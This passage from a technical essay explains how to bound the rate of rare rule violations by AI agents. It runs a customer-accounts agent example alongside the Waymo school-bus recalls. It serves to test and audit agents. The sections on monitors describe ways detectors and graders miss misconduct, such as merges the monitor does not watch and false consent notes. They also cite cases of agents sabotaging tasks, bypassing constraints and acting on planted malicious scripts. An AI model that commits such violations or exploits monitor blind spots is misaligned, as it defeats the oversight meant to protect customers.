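The rule of three also assumes that the results did not affect the length of the test. Suppose the developer wants to claim a rate below 3 in 100,000 and plans 100,000 episodes, but the monitor records a violation. With one violation, about 158,000 episodes would bring the bound down to 3 in 100,000, so the developer keeps testing. If a second violation occurs, the developer extends the test to 210,000 episodes, and after a third, to 259,000.

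Each of these bounds would be correct if the developer had chosen that test length in advance. But allowing the test to end at any of the four points gives the agent several chances to pass. An agent whose true violation rate was exactly 3 in 100,000 would pass the original test 5% of the time, but it would pass at one of the four points about 11% of the time. That probability would keep rising if there were no limit on extensions.

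*How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024), a paper on testing learned robot behavior, recommends writing down the number of trials and the rule for sampling starting conditions before the first trial. For developers who want to watch the results and decide when to stop, it recommends confidence sequences, which are bounds that remain valid whenever the test ends. A simpler method is to plan a fixed number of looks at the results and divide the 5% among them. With four looks, each gets 1.25%, and zero violations in 100,000 episodes supports a bound of 4.4 in 100,000 instead of 3.

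### Fixing a failure and running the test again

Developers normally fix the violations they find. If they then rerun the same episodes, a clean result may show only that the agent now handles those episodes correctly.

Suppose 1 in 10,000 customer messages leads the accounts agent to delete an account without consent, each because of a different odd wording. A test of 100,000 episodes would reveal about ten such messages. The developer adds an instruction for each one and reruns the test, which now finds no violations. The rule of three would give a bound of 3 in 100,000. But if the new instructions help only with those ten wordings, the rate on new messages is still almost 1 in 10,000, or about 1,000 violations in 10 million episodes.

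The old episodes remain useful for checking that the fix worked, but only new episodes drawn from the same distribution count toward the bound for the repaired agent. If the developer fixes and retests the agent many times, a version that still violates the policy may pass by chance, even if every test uses new episodes. A version with a true violation rate of 3 in 100,000 has a 5% chance of completing 100,000 episodes without a violation, so the chance that at least one of ten such versions passes is about 40%.

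Developers can allow for this by halving the permitted chance of error at every attempt, starting with 2.5% for the first version and 1.25% for the second. The total chance of error then never exceeds 5%. To support a claim that the violation rate is at most 3 in 100,000, the first version must complete about 123,000 clean episodes, and each further version about 23,000 more than the one before. The extra testing is modest, but the method depends on the developer keeping a record of every failed attempt.

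### Testing many rules at once

The accounts agent might have 20 rules, such as never revealing one customer's address to another. If the developer calculates a separate 95% bound for each, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one bound is too low can reach 64%.

If the agent broke none of the rules in 100,000 episodes, the developer doesn't need to correct for testing several rules. The developer can count a violation of any rule as the same event, whose rate is below 3 in 100,000 episodes with 95% confidence. This bound also applies to each rule, because no single rule's violation rate can exceed the combined rate.

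If the agent breaks three of the 20 rules and the developer advertises the other 17, those 17 may look clean partly because the developer picked them after seeing the results. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, corrects for this by including every comparison, not only the ones a user would like to report. It offers Holm's method, which limits the chance of making any false claim, and the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of claims that are false. Holm's method is stricter and is usually the right choice for claims about safety rules. The simplest correction that limits the chance of any false claim divides the 5% by all 20 rules, which gives each of the 17 clean rules a bound of 6 in 100,000.

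### Counting steps as trials

An agent that takes 40 actions per episode takes 100,000 actions in 2,500 episodes. If the developer enters 100,000 into the rule of three, the bound is again 3 in 100,000, but per action rather than per episode. Over 40 actions, it adds up to about 0.12% per episode, the same bound that the rule gives for 2,500 clean episodes. At that rate, ten million episodes could contain 12,000 with a violation, 40 times as many as a reader would expect if they took "3 in 100,000" as a rate per episode.

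The figure may also be too low as an upper bound on the violation rate per action. Actions in an episode share a customer, a conversation and any earlier misunderstanding, so an agent that wrongly treats the customer as having consented may delete several accounts in a row. Miller makes the same objection to treating several answers to one question as independent. In addition, most of the accounts agent's actions are lookups, which can't break the rule about deletion.

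Whole episodes can also depend on each other. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe two ways software failures cluster. Inputs that cause failures may arrive in succession, or one failure may corrupt the program's internal state and make the next more likely. Independence is easier to defend if the system resets between tasks. For the accounts agent, that means clearing its memory and restoring the test database before every episode.

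### Why a uniform prior can mislead

The calculations so far use only the test results. A developer may know more, for instance that engineers have checked the deletion tool's code. Bayesian inference can include such knowledge in a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible violation rate before the test. It then combines the prior with the test results to give a posterior distribution.

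Analysts who want to avoid adding opinions often choose a uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n clean episodes, this prior gives a 95% posterior probability that the rate is below about 3/(n + 1), which is practically the same bound as the rule of three. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, object that the uniform prior puts half of its probability on rates above 50%, which is absurd for most rare events. Statisticians also regard the Jeffreys prior as neutral, but it favors rates near 0 and 100% and gives noticeably different results for the accounts agent.

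| Prior | 95% upper limit | Expected violations in 10 million episodes | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 3.0 in 100,000 | 100 | 1% |
| Jeffreys | 1.9 in 100,000 | 50 | 10% |

Because the test recorded no violations, the choice of prior changes the estimated probability of a year without violations by a factor of ten. The two priors would give almost the same estimate if the test had recorded hundreds.

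Winkler and colleagues prefer a prior based on existing knowledge. In their example, an established contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients before a scan, causes serious reactions in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one has caused none in 167. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's rate. They instead assume an average rate of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, the upper limit becomes 0.11%. This is much more plausible if the new agent resembles the old one, but the reduction comes largely from that assumption, and 167 patients are too few to test it well.

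### Conservative Bayesian inference

Most people couldn't defend a complete prior distribution for a new agent's violation rate, but they may be able to defend a single statement about it, such as 90% confidence that the rate is below some target. Of all the priors compatible with that statement, conservative Bayesian inference uses the one that leads to the least confidence in the claim.

In the version that Zhao, Salako and colleagues apply to self-driving cars, ε is the rate the engineers aimed for, θ is the confidence before testing that they achieved it, and p is the higher rate that the claim must rule out. After a clean test, the worst prior has only two possible rates. It places probability θ exactly at ε, because among the acceptable rates this one makes a clean test least likely. It places the remaining 1 − θ just above p, because among the unacceptable rates this one makes a clean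 test most likely. After n clean trials, the confidence that the rate is no higher than p is therefore at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Setting this equal to the required confidence c and solving for n gives, for small rates,

n ≈ ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε)

Zhao, Salako and colleagues use RAND's benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for p and assume that the engineers aimed for a car 100 times safer. If the assessor starts with 90% confidence that they succeeded, the logarithm is 0.747, and 69 million miles without a death are enough for 95% confidence. If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence, the logarithm is 5.14 and it takes 476 million miles. RAND's figure of 275 million miles corresponds to starting confidence of about 50%.

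Deaths during the test quickly weaken the case. In one example, 43 people die and the company wants to show a fatality rate 20% below that of human drivers. The conservative method, starting from 90% confidence, requires about 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion under RAND's approach.

The worst prior depends on the question, so an analyst can't reuse the one above to estimate, say, the expected number of violations. Zhao, Salako and colleagues show that doing so gives overly optimistic results. Winkler and colleagues describe a similar mistake in medicine. A newborn tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative. Using the rule of three's upper limit as the test's false-positive rate seemed cautious, but it put the baby's chance of having the disorder at 1.8%, compared with 5.3% using Winkler and colleagues' own estimate of the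 rate.

The formula still assumes independent trials. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warn that in the worst case, ignoring even slight correlations between failures can produce dangerously optimistic claims. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, they extend the conservative method to assessors who are unsure whether trials are independent, and find that a long clean test can eventually reduce an assessor's confidence. Even a good agent with a small, independent chance of failure on each trial should eventually fail, so a very long clean run can make it more plausible that the agent is a bad one whose failures come in long spells, and that the test may have fallen between them. A few isolated failures would be evidence against long spells, which is why,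 in some of their scenarios, a system with no failures earns less confidence than one with some.

### When prior evidence adds something

The test's contribution is easier to see in odds. A starting confidence of 90% that the engineers met their target means odds of 9 to 1, and 95% means 19 to 1. In the driving example, 69 million miles only about double the odds, and the rest of the final confidence was there before the test began. An assessor who started with 95% confidence would need no test driving.

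This is reasonable if the starting confidence has its own evidence. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods, and on how often similarly verified systems later proved free of faults. For the accounts agent, the equivalent might be a small program that checks the consent record before every deletion, together with the fault history of similar programs. The agent's low violation rate in training would be a poor basis for the starting confidence, for the same reasons it is a poor basis for the claim of zero violations. If the only prior statement concerns ε, no amount of testing without violations can support a rate below ε.

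Suppose the developer of the accounts agent wants to claim at most one expected violation in 10 million episodes, and is 90% confident before testing that the true rate is 100 times lower. The conservative method then requires about 7.5 million clean episodes instead of 30 million. The developer's 100,000 episodes would raise the confidence only from 90% to 90.1%, so a claim based on them would rest almost entirely on what the developer believed before testing.

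## How to check that a violation would have been recorded

The accounts agent's bound of 3 violations in 100,000 episodes holds only if the monitor would have recorded every violation. The less sensitive the monitor is, the weaker the claim that the same clean test supports.

### How missed violations change the bound

Let s be the detector's sensitivity, here the share of violating episodes that it records. An agent with a violation rate of p then produces recorded violations at a rate of only sp. A test of n independent episodes ends with a clean record with probability (1 − sp)^n, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives a 95% bound of about

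p = 3/(ns)

At a sensitivity of 80%, the accounts agent's bound rises to 3.75 violations per 100,000 episodes, or 375 in 10 million. At 20%, it rises to 15 per 100,000. More testing can compensate for low sensitivity, but if sensitivity is zero, no number of episodes gives a bound.

Sensitivity usually differs between kinds of violation. Suppose the monitor watches only calls to the deletion tool, but the agent can also erase an account by merging it into another. Even a billion clean episodes would put no limit on how often the agent erases accounts this way. Unless the developer knows which kinds of violation the agent commits, the safe value for s is the lowest sensitivity for any kind, not the average.

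If the detector has recorded some violations, the Rogan-Gladen formula estimates the true rate from the recorded one. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models that grade other models:

p = (r + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Here r is the recorded rate and c is the specificity, the share of clean episodes that the detector leaves unflagged. When r is zero, the formula gives zero or a negative number, however poor the detector is. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports an example from a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automated gate flagged none of 100 conversations, but human review of the same 100 confirmed 23 defects. The paper concludes that a zero count is uninformative about the true rate without independent human data. Such data can restore an upper bound if they show that the detector catches a known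 share of violations. This gate caught none of the 23 defects, so its sensitivity could be zero and its clean record supports no bound.

### Turning the rule into a test

A program can test the rule "Never delete an account without recorded consent" once the developer specifies which records to compare. For each account that exists before an episode but not after it, the program can look for a consent entry that the customer made before the deletion and had not withdrawn by then.

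The developer still has to settle ambiguous cases, such as whether one holder of a joint account can consent for both, and whether deactivating an account counts as deletion if the system erases it 30 days later. The developer should decide these before the run, because afterward they will know which interpretation gives a count of zero violations.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) shows how much such decisions matter. Two annotators used the same policy document to label 120 episodes from τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. In only 65% of episodes did they agree on whether the agent had complied. They then decided to judge the final state and ignore missteps the agent had corrected, and relabeled the episodes. Agreement rose to 74%, which is still modest after allowing for chance. Both annotators also labeled more episodes compliant, so the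 new criterion lowered the violation count without any change in the agents.

Developers can avoid some ambiguity by designing the test environment around the rule. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) builds opportunities to cheat into an environment so a program can check whether the agent took them. For the accounts agent, the developer could fill the test database with accounts whose consent status is known, including some whose owners have withdrawn consent.

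### Planting 50 violations and finding 40

To measure sensitivity, the developer can plant known violations among the test episodes and count how many reach the final report. The planted cases should pass through the whole chain, because a violation can get lost after the detector has flagged it. In another set of 220 conversations, the ordering agent's language-model judge noted a suspected bug in 125. Of these notes, 114 described faults in the order confirmation or the cart. The scoring form had no category for such faults, so the judge filed 113 of them under "brand voice". The gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks, and none of the notes was recorded as a failure.

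A detector may also never run. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) found that τ-bench scores an episode only if it ends in certain ways, so some episodes went ungraded. Grading all of them reversed 48 of 351 pairwise comparisons between agent runs. The missing grades made an agent look worse, but a violation monitor that fails to run makes an agent look better. Only episodes for which the monitor returned a result should therefore count toward n.

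Suppose the developer plants 50 unauthorized deletions and the monitor records 40. The estimated sensitivity is 80%, but a monitor with a lower sensitivity could have caught 40 by luck. To keep the total chance of error at 5%, the developer can allow 2.5% for the sensitivity and 2.5% for the violation rate. The lower bound on s is the value at which the monitor would catch 40 or more of 50 only 2.5% of the time, which is 66%. For the clean test, 97.5% confidence replaces the 3 in the rule of three with 3.7. The corrected bound is therefore

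3.7 / (100,000 × 0.66) ≈ 5.6 in 100,000

| Evidence about the monitor | Bound per 100,000 episodes | Violations in 10 million episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed to catch everything | 3.0 | 300 |
| Assumed to catch exactly 80% | 3.75 | 375 |
| Caught 40 of 50 planted | 5.6 | about 560 |
| Caught 400 of 500 planted | 4.8 | about 480 |
| Caught 50 of 50 planted | 4.0 | about 400 |

Improving the monitor until it catches all 50 planted violations helps more than planting ten times as many. The developer then needs to plant new violations to measure the improved monitor's sensitivity, but can run it on the stored test episodes without repeating those episodes.

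The calculation also assumes that real violations resemble the planted mix. If the 50 planted cases were ten each of five kinds, the monitor could have caught 40 by catching eight of each kind, or by catching all of four kinds and none of the fifth. If it missed the fifth kind entirely, the 5.6 figure would be meaningless for an agent whose violations are all of that kind.

### Why planted violations may be easier to spot

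The person who plants violations to test a monitor often has the same ideas about misconduct as the person who wrote it, so outsiders who don't know how the monitor works are more likely to find its gaps.

*AgentSpy* (2026) tested a rule-based monitor by planting malicious scripts in a coding agent's instruction files. The agent carried out the planted behavior in 18 of 25 runs. The monitor detected 14 of these and raised no false alarms in the 32 runs without the behavior. One script added an attacker's address to the settings of Git, a tool for sharing code, but the agent never sent anything there. Changing the settings was not one of the boundary crossings that the monitor watches for, such as connecting to an unlisted server. The 78% detection rate therefore depends on how many scripts like this the test included.

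Planted misconduct can also contain clues that it was planted. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a collection of 10,919 agent transcripts for testing monitors. It includes 103 cases in which agents bypassed a task's constraints unprompted, and 1,505 runs with misbehavior that METR had prompted. The prompted models often mentioned in their reasoning that the user had told them to sabotage the task, so METR had another model edit out these remarks. The best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the misbehavior while flagging 5% of benign runs. However, METR cautions that the prompted examples are often obvious, and that the unprompted ones are few and lack variety.

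Altering ordinary episodes is more realistic. The developer of the accounts agent could take a legitimate deletion and remove the consent entry from the database but leave the conversation unchanged. Some planted cases should include a false note by the agent that the customer consented. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) found that language models have much more trouble detecting cheating that depends on meaning than cheating visible in the form of the code. The four violations recorded in training are realistic but can't be used to estimate sensitivity, because the developer knows about them only through the monitor.

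Planting more cases does not remove the assumption that the monitor catches real violations as often as planted ones. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) makes this point about a corrected comparison based on 48 labeled cases per condition. The corrected difference could lie anywhere from −15 to +20 percentage points. A larger sample would narrow that range, but the result would still depend on the grader making the same errors on the cases of interest as on the labeled ones. The assumption may also fail when the agent changes, since a new version may break the rule in ways the monitor detects less often.

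### What different detectors miss

Checks on system state compare the database before and after an episode. They suit the deletion rule because an account either disappeared or did not. Im tested a simple version that compares only whether a task required a database change with whether one occurred. It caught all 11 forbidden changes that the annotators had confirmed. That score follows from the definitions, because Im counted only changes that the benchmark's answer key did not require, and the check flags every such change. It missed 25 episodes in which a change was required but the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time.

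State checks also don't test how the agent reached the final state. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 τ²-bench episodes with perfect scores and found that 48 broke at least one procedural rule. Some of these violations were minor, such as doing arithmetic without the required calculator. Palumbo and colleagues audited the benchmark's retail tasks and found more serious violations. In two full-score episodes, for example, the agent changed a customer's address without first getting confirmation.

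Rules applied to the log can check the order of events and the details of each tool call. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), such rules found 27 safety violations in more than 2,000 episodes from five models. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model used as a grader, read the full conversations and the rules' source code but missed 12 of the 27. With the complete server logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms. *Claw-Eval* reports that the grader sometimes rationalized what the agent had done. Rules can also miss violations. Wu and Gong's checker had complete information about the simulated company but still missed 37 violations that human reviewers had confirmed.

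Other recent studies compared language-model graders with human labels. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) used a committee of Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 on 30 agent runs. *PROBE* (2026) had two annotators label 208 decisions about four policies. The last column of the table shows the bound that 100,000 clean episodes would give if each grader's observed sensitivity were exact.

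| Study | Grader | Known violations | Missed | Bound per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Im | gpt-4.1-mini, full conversation | 11 | 10 | 33 |
| Im | GPT-5.6 Sol, without the policy | 11 | 6 | 6.6 |
| Im | GPT-5.6 Sol, with the policy | 11 | 0 | 3.0 |
| *Claw-Eval* | Gemini 3 Flash | 27 | 12 | 5.4 |
| *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* | Committee of three models | 5 | 4 | 15 |
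| *PROBE* | Language-model judge | about 41 | 4 | 3.3 |

With so few known violations, the true sensitivities are very uncertain. The graders with the fewest misses also raised many false alarms. With the policy in its prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol marked as failures 40 of the 55 episodes that the annotators considered fully correct, and the judge in *PROBE* wrongly reported 121 violations.

False alarms matter even when the final count is zero, because reviewers who dismiss them may also dismiss real violations. A monitor that flags 5% of benign runs would flag about 5,000 of the accounts agent's 100,000 episodes if all were clean. "No recorded violations" would then mean that reviewers had dismissed all 5,000 flags. If the monitor flags 90% of real violations and reviewers uphold 90% of those flags, the sensitivity of the whole process is 81%.

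Developers often report how frequently a grader agrees with people, but a grader can agree with them often and still miss every violation. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a GPT-5.4 judge matched the human label in 85% of the cases on which two annotators agreed. A grader that approved everything would also score 85% if 15% of episodes contained violations. On policy compliance, Im found that approving every episode would have matched the human labels about 69% of the time, and none of the four automated methods in the main comparison did better. Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since Im's main judge repeated its own verdict in 98% of episodes.

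### Reviewing episodes that raised no flag

Human review of unflagged episodes can reveal kinds of violation that nobody thought to plant. If reviewers find nothing in a random sample of 1,000, the rule of three puts an upper bound of about 0.3% on the violation rate among unflagged episodes. That would still allow up to 30,000 violations in 10 million episodes, so a random sample mainly exposes common misses.

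For rare violations, reviewers should focus on episodes in which a violation was possible. Only about 40 of the accounts agent's test episodes contained a deletion decision, so people can read every one of those. The developer should find these episodes without relying on the monitor, for example by comparing lists of accounts before and after each episode and searching the conversations for requests to leave. The random sample can then cover the remaining episodes.

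Reviewers also miss things. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently label 80 of the ordering agent's conversations. One flagged 15 and the other 9, and in seven of their eight disagreements, one of them had missed a real defect. Mixing planted violations into the reviewers' sample measures their sensitivity in the same way as the monitor's.

### When the log leaves out detail

Reviewers can judge only what the log preserves. If the consent database stores each customer's current status but no history, reviewers cannot later tell whether a customer had consented at the time of a deletion.

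Missing detail can also undermine an assessor's attempt to be cautious. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a planned maneuver or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by allowing an unsafe maneuver. Their coarse log contains the number of failures but not the type of each. They analyze coarse and detailed logs with conservative Bayesian inference, which uses the prior least favorable to the claim.

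The two logs supported the same claims if the monitor had never failed, but different claims after a single failure. In one example, the monitor completes about 900 billion classifications without a failure, enough for 95% confidence in a certain bound, and then fails once. To regain that confidence, the assessor needs about 10 trillion further failure-free classifications with the detailed log, but appears to need only about a thousandth as many with the coarse log.

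The difference arises because a skeptic could believe that a good monitor almost never makes one of the two errors. If that error occurs, it is strong evidence that the monitor is bad. The coarse log does not record which error occurred, so the calculation uses only the total failure probability and the skeptic's belief has no effect. The figure of 10 trillion also depends on assuming that each type of error has some minimum probability, however tiny. Without that assumption, no number of further successes restores the lost confidence.

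An assessor with only a coarse log can stay cautious by repeating the calculation for every possible combination of failure types and using the lowest confidence that results. With two failures, there are three combinations to check. The accounts agent's test recorded no failures, so it does not need this step, but a later test with one failure would need it if the log recorded only "policy error". Salako and Muhammad assume that the log counts every failure correctly, so their method does not correct for violations that the detector missed.

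## How to measure which states and actions the test has not covered

Even a perfect monitor can record a violation only if the agent has a chance to commit one. In the accounts agent's test, just 40 of the 100,000 episodes contained a deletion decision.

The evidence about how the agent handles deletion therefore comes from 40 trials. With no violations in those trials, the exact 95% upper bound on the rate of deletion without consent is 1 − 0.05^(1/40), or 7.2%. An agent that deleted without consent at 1% of its deletion decisions would pass the whole test about 67% of the time (0.99^40). At a rate of 5%, it would still pass 13% of the time.

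These figures are consistent with the bound of 3 violations per 100,000 episodes, since multiplying 7.2% by the share of episodes with a deletion decision, 0.04%, gives 2.9 in 100,000. The figure per episode is low because, as in training, few customers asked to leave. Deletion decisions will be 50 times as common in deployment, so the developer needs a bound per decision before reweighting the results to match deployment.

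### A separate bound for each kind of decision

The developer can start by listing every action, or sequence of actions, that could break the rule. The accounts agent could call the deletion tool, merge one account into another, or write a false consent entry and then delete the account. For each entry on the list, the developer describes the states in which the agent could take the action and would have some reason to. A program then searches the logs for those states and counts the episodes that reached them. The developer calculates a separate bound on the violation rate for each group of episodes and adds tests to the groups with low counts.

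The count should include only states in which the forbidden action is available and something favors it, such as an impatient customer or an instruction to close requests quickly. Counting every state in which the action is available would be misleading. The deletion tool is available in every episode, so the count would be 100,000 and the bound would again be 3 in 100,000. One way to check the chosen states is to remove the rule from the instructions and run the agent again from the same states. If it then deletes many accounts without consent, the states do test whether it follows the rule, but if it still deletes nothing, they test very little.

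Suppose the 40 deletion decisions fall into four groups, and the developer's list contains a fifth that the test never reached.

| Situation, with no valid consent on record | Decisions in the test | 95% bound on violations per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Customer asks directly for deletion | 27 | 10.5% |
| Customer hints at wanting to leave | 9 | 28% |
| Customer wrongly claims to have consented already | 3 | 63% |
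| Customer consented but later withdrew consent | 1 | 95% |
| Merging two accounts would erase one of them | 0 | No bound |

The 7.2% figure applies to the mix of decisions in the test. It provides little information about customers who have withdrawn consent, because the agent encountered only one such customer.

A bound of 1% requires 299 clean decisions in each group. At the test's mix of requests, collecting that many deletion decisions of any kind would take about 750,000 episodes. If the developer instead writes requests that lead straight to the decision, bringing all five groups up to 299 takes 1,455 more episodes. For 95% confidence that all five bounds hold at once, each group needs 459 clean decisions. With requests written this way, reaching either target takes a small fraction of the original 100,000 episodes.

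The added requests should vary as much as real ones do, since variations of one template provide little new evidence. They should also resemble the real requests in their group. If every invented customer who withdrew consent says so in the first message, the tests may not show how the agent handles customers whose withdrawal appears only in an old database entry.

### States never reached and actions never chosen

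The group with 27 decisions and the group with none look the same in a log of tool calls, because neither contains a violation. But the agent had 27 opportunities to delete an account after a direct request and took none of them, which is evidence about its behavior. It never had an opportunity to erase an account through a merge, so the test provides no evidence about merges. To tell these cases apart, the test software has to record the opportunities as well as the actions. For the accounts agent, that means logging which tools it had, what the consent record contained and what the customer had asked for.

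An action can also be missing from the test by accident. Developers often run agents in a copy of the real system with some functions switched off. If the copy has no merge tool, the agent can't choose to merge accounts, and even a thousand requests about duplicate accounts would count as zero trials of that action.

An earlier step can keep the test from reaching the states that matter. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) gives the example of a file format that starts with a fixed sequence known as a magic number. A program does little with a file that lacks this sequence, so randomly generated files leave most of the program untested. The accounts agent's identity check could have the same effect if most simulated customers fail it, because few would then reach a deletion decision.

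The agent's own behavior can also keep it out of a state. Suppose it hands every customer who mentions a duplicate account to a human colleague. It would violate no rules on merging accounts as long as it kept handing those customers over. An update that made it hand over fewer of them could lead to thousands of merge decisions of a kind the developer had never tested.

If the test software saved the state before each decision, the developer can estimate how likely the agent was to take an available action it did not choose by running it from that state 100 times. If none of those runs violates the policy, the 95% upper bound on the elicitation probability, the chance of a violation each time the agent faces that exact state, is about 3%. Running the agent 100 times from each of the 40 states does not produce 4,000 independent decisions, because the repeated runs add no new states. If the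 agent always broke the rule in 5% of deletion states and never in the rest, a sample of 40 states would miss all the bad ones 13% of the time, no matter how many times the developer ran the agent from each sampled state.

### Driverless cars and stopped school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi subsidiary, had a failure of this kind in September 2025. Its software had passed 100 million miles in July and was adding about two million a week, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the document with which the US road-safety regulator opened an investigation. On September 22, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, then drove around it, passing close to students who were getting off.

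NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The software has features that keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated August 20, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. The features were older, but according to Waymo the behavior appeared only with this release. The first 100 million miles were driven on earlier versions, so they could not have revealed it.

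In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025), which corresponds to counting the accounts agent's deletion decisions. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses in Texas*, Waymo's chief safety officer says that its cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". The recall report links 12 police citations to improper passing, all within about seven weeks. That is one citation per 1.2 million miles at two million miles a week, or one per 3,000 encounters if "thousands" means 5,000. The rate per encounter is more useful for judging how the cars behave around school buses.

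The true rate was probably higher, because not every violation leads to a citation. Austin ISD, the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 violations in the first months of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo wrote on November 5 that it had updated the software. Waymo did not finish installing the update until November 17, so some of the five may have involved cars still running the old version.

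The update also left other ways to commit the same violation. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote human assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Testing only the software's judgment about blocking buses would not have exposed this failure. A list of ways to break the rule would have needed to include wrong advice from a person.

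In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it was reviewing had happened after Waymo finished the update. In The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, Waymo says it has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but some violations may not have been cited, and the period includes the summer break, when few school buses run.

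Waymo's claim that its cars behave better around school buses than human drivers do is much weaker than a claim that they never pass a stopped school bus. Waymo's claim may well be true. Five other vehicles passed the same bus in Austin on January 12, and nobody has reported a collision in the school-bus cases.

Rare situations other than school buses also caused trouble. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a recall Waymo issued in May 2026 because its cars might slow down but not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports two more recalls in November, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a police officer directs traffic. A developer can write tests for each of these situations once someone has thought of it, but it is harder to estimate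 how many situations nobody has thought of.

### Estimating the probability of an unseen situation

The Good-Turing estimate, published in 1953 and named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, addresses this problem using only the test results. The developer sorts the episodes into kinds of situation and counts the kinds that occurred exactly once. If f₁ is that count and n is the number of episodes, the estimated probability that the next episode belongs to a kind absent from the test is

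f₁ / n

Suppose the developer sorts the accounts agent's 100,000 test episodes by type of request, consent status and tools used, and finds that 400 kinds of situation occurred exactly once. If deployment has the same mix as the test, an estimated 400/100,000, or 0.4%, of deployment episodes will involve a kind of situation that the test never included. That is about 40,000 of the company's 10 million episodes a year.

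The formula works because a test episode chosen at random can stand in for the next customer. Its kind is missing from the rest of the test only if that kind occurred exactly once, which has probability f₁/n. The match is close, except that the chosen episode is compared with n − 1 episodes instead of n. This hardly matters, because the estimate is off by at most 1/n on average, whatever the true distribution, as Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017) explain in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*.

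Any single estimate can be further off because of chance. Rajaraman and colleagues show that for large n, the expected squared error is approximately

(1/n) × [2f₂/n + (f₁/n)(1 − f₁/n)]

with f₁ and f₂ replaced by their expected values, where f₂ counts the kinds that occurred exactly twice. If the accounts agent's test contained 100 such kinds, the typical error would be about 0.02 percentage points, so 0.4% would be a fairly precise figure. In the worst case, the expected squared error is about 0.61/n, which gives a typical error of 0.25 percentage points for 100,000 episodes.

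The method works less well for the deletion decisions alone. Only one group in the table occurred exactly once, so the estimate is 1/40, or 2.5%. With a sample of 40, the worst-case formula gives a typical error of around 12 percentage points, so the test is too small to show how many kinds of deletion decision it missed.

### Residual risk in software testing

Böhme brought this method to software testing from ecology, where researchers use it to estimate how many species a survey has missed. He applies it to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer generates huge numbers of inputs for another program and checks whether any exposes an error. Each kind of behavior, such as a path through the tested program's code, counts as a species. Engineers had no accepted way to interpret a fuzzing run that found no errors. Böhme describes a company whose fuzzer helps certify medical devices. The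 certification scheme didn't specify how much fuzzing was enough or how much risk could remain, so individual researchers decided from experience when to stop.

He argues that an error can be treated as a species of its own. If the fuzzer has found no errors, they all belong to unseen species, so the chance that the next input exposes one can't exceed the total probability of all unseen species. The Good-Turing estimate of that total is therefore an estimated upper bound on the residual risk.

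*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) tested the approach on six security-critical open-source programs, running the fuzzer AFL for a combined 8.2 months. It reports that the estimates had reasonably low bias and high precision, and that both improved as AFL generated more inputs. The estimate from one run was also fairly representative of other runs of the same length. This was a demanding test because AFL uses the results of earlier inputs to choose later ones, whereas the theory assumes independent samples. Böhme calls the study preliminary, and it tested only conventional programs, so it does not establish how well the estimate would work for a learned agent.

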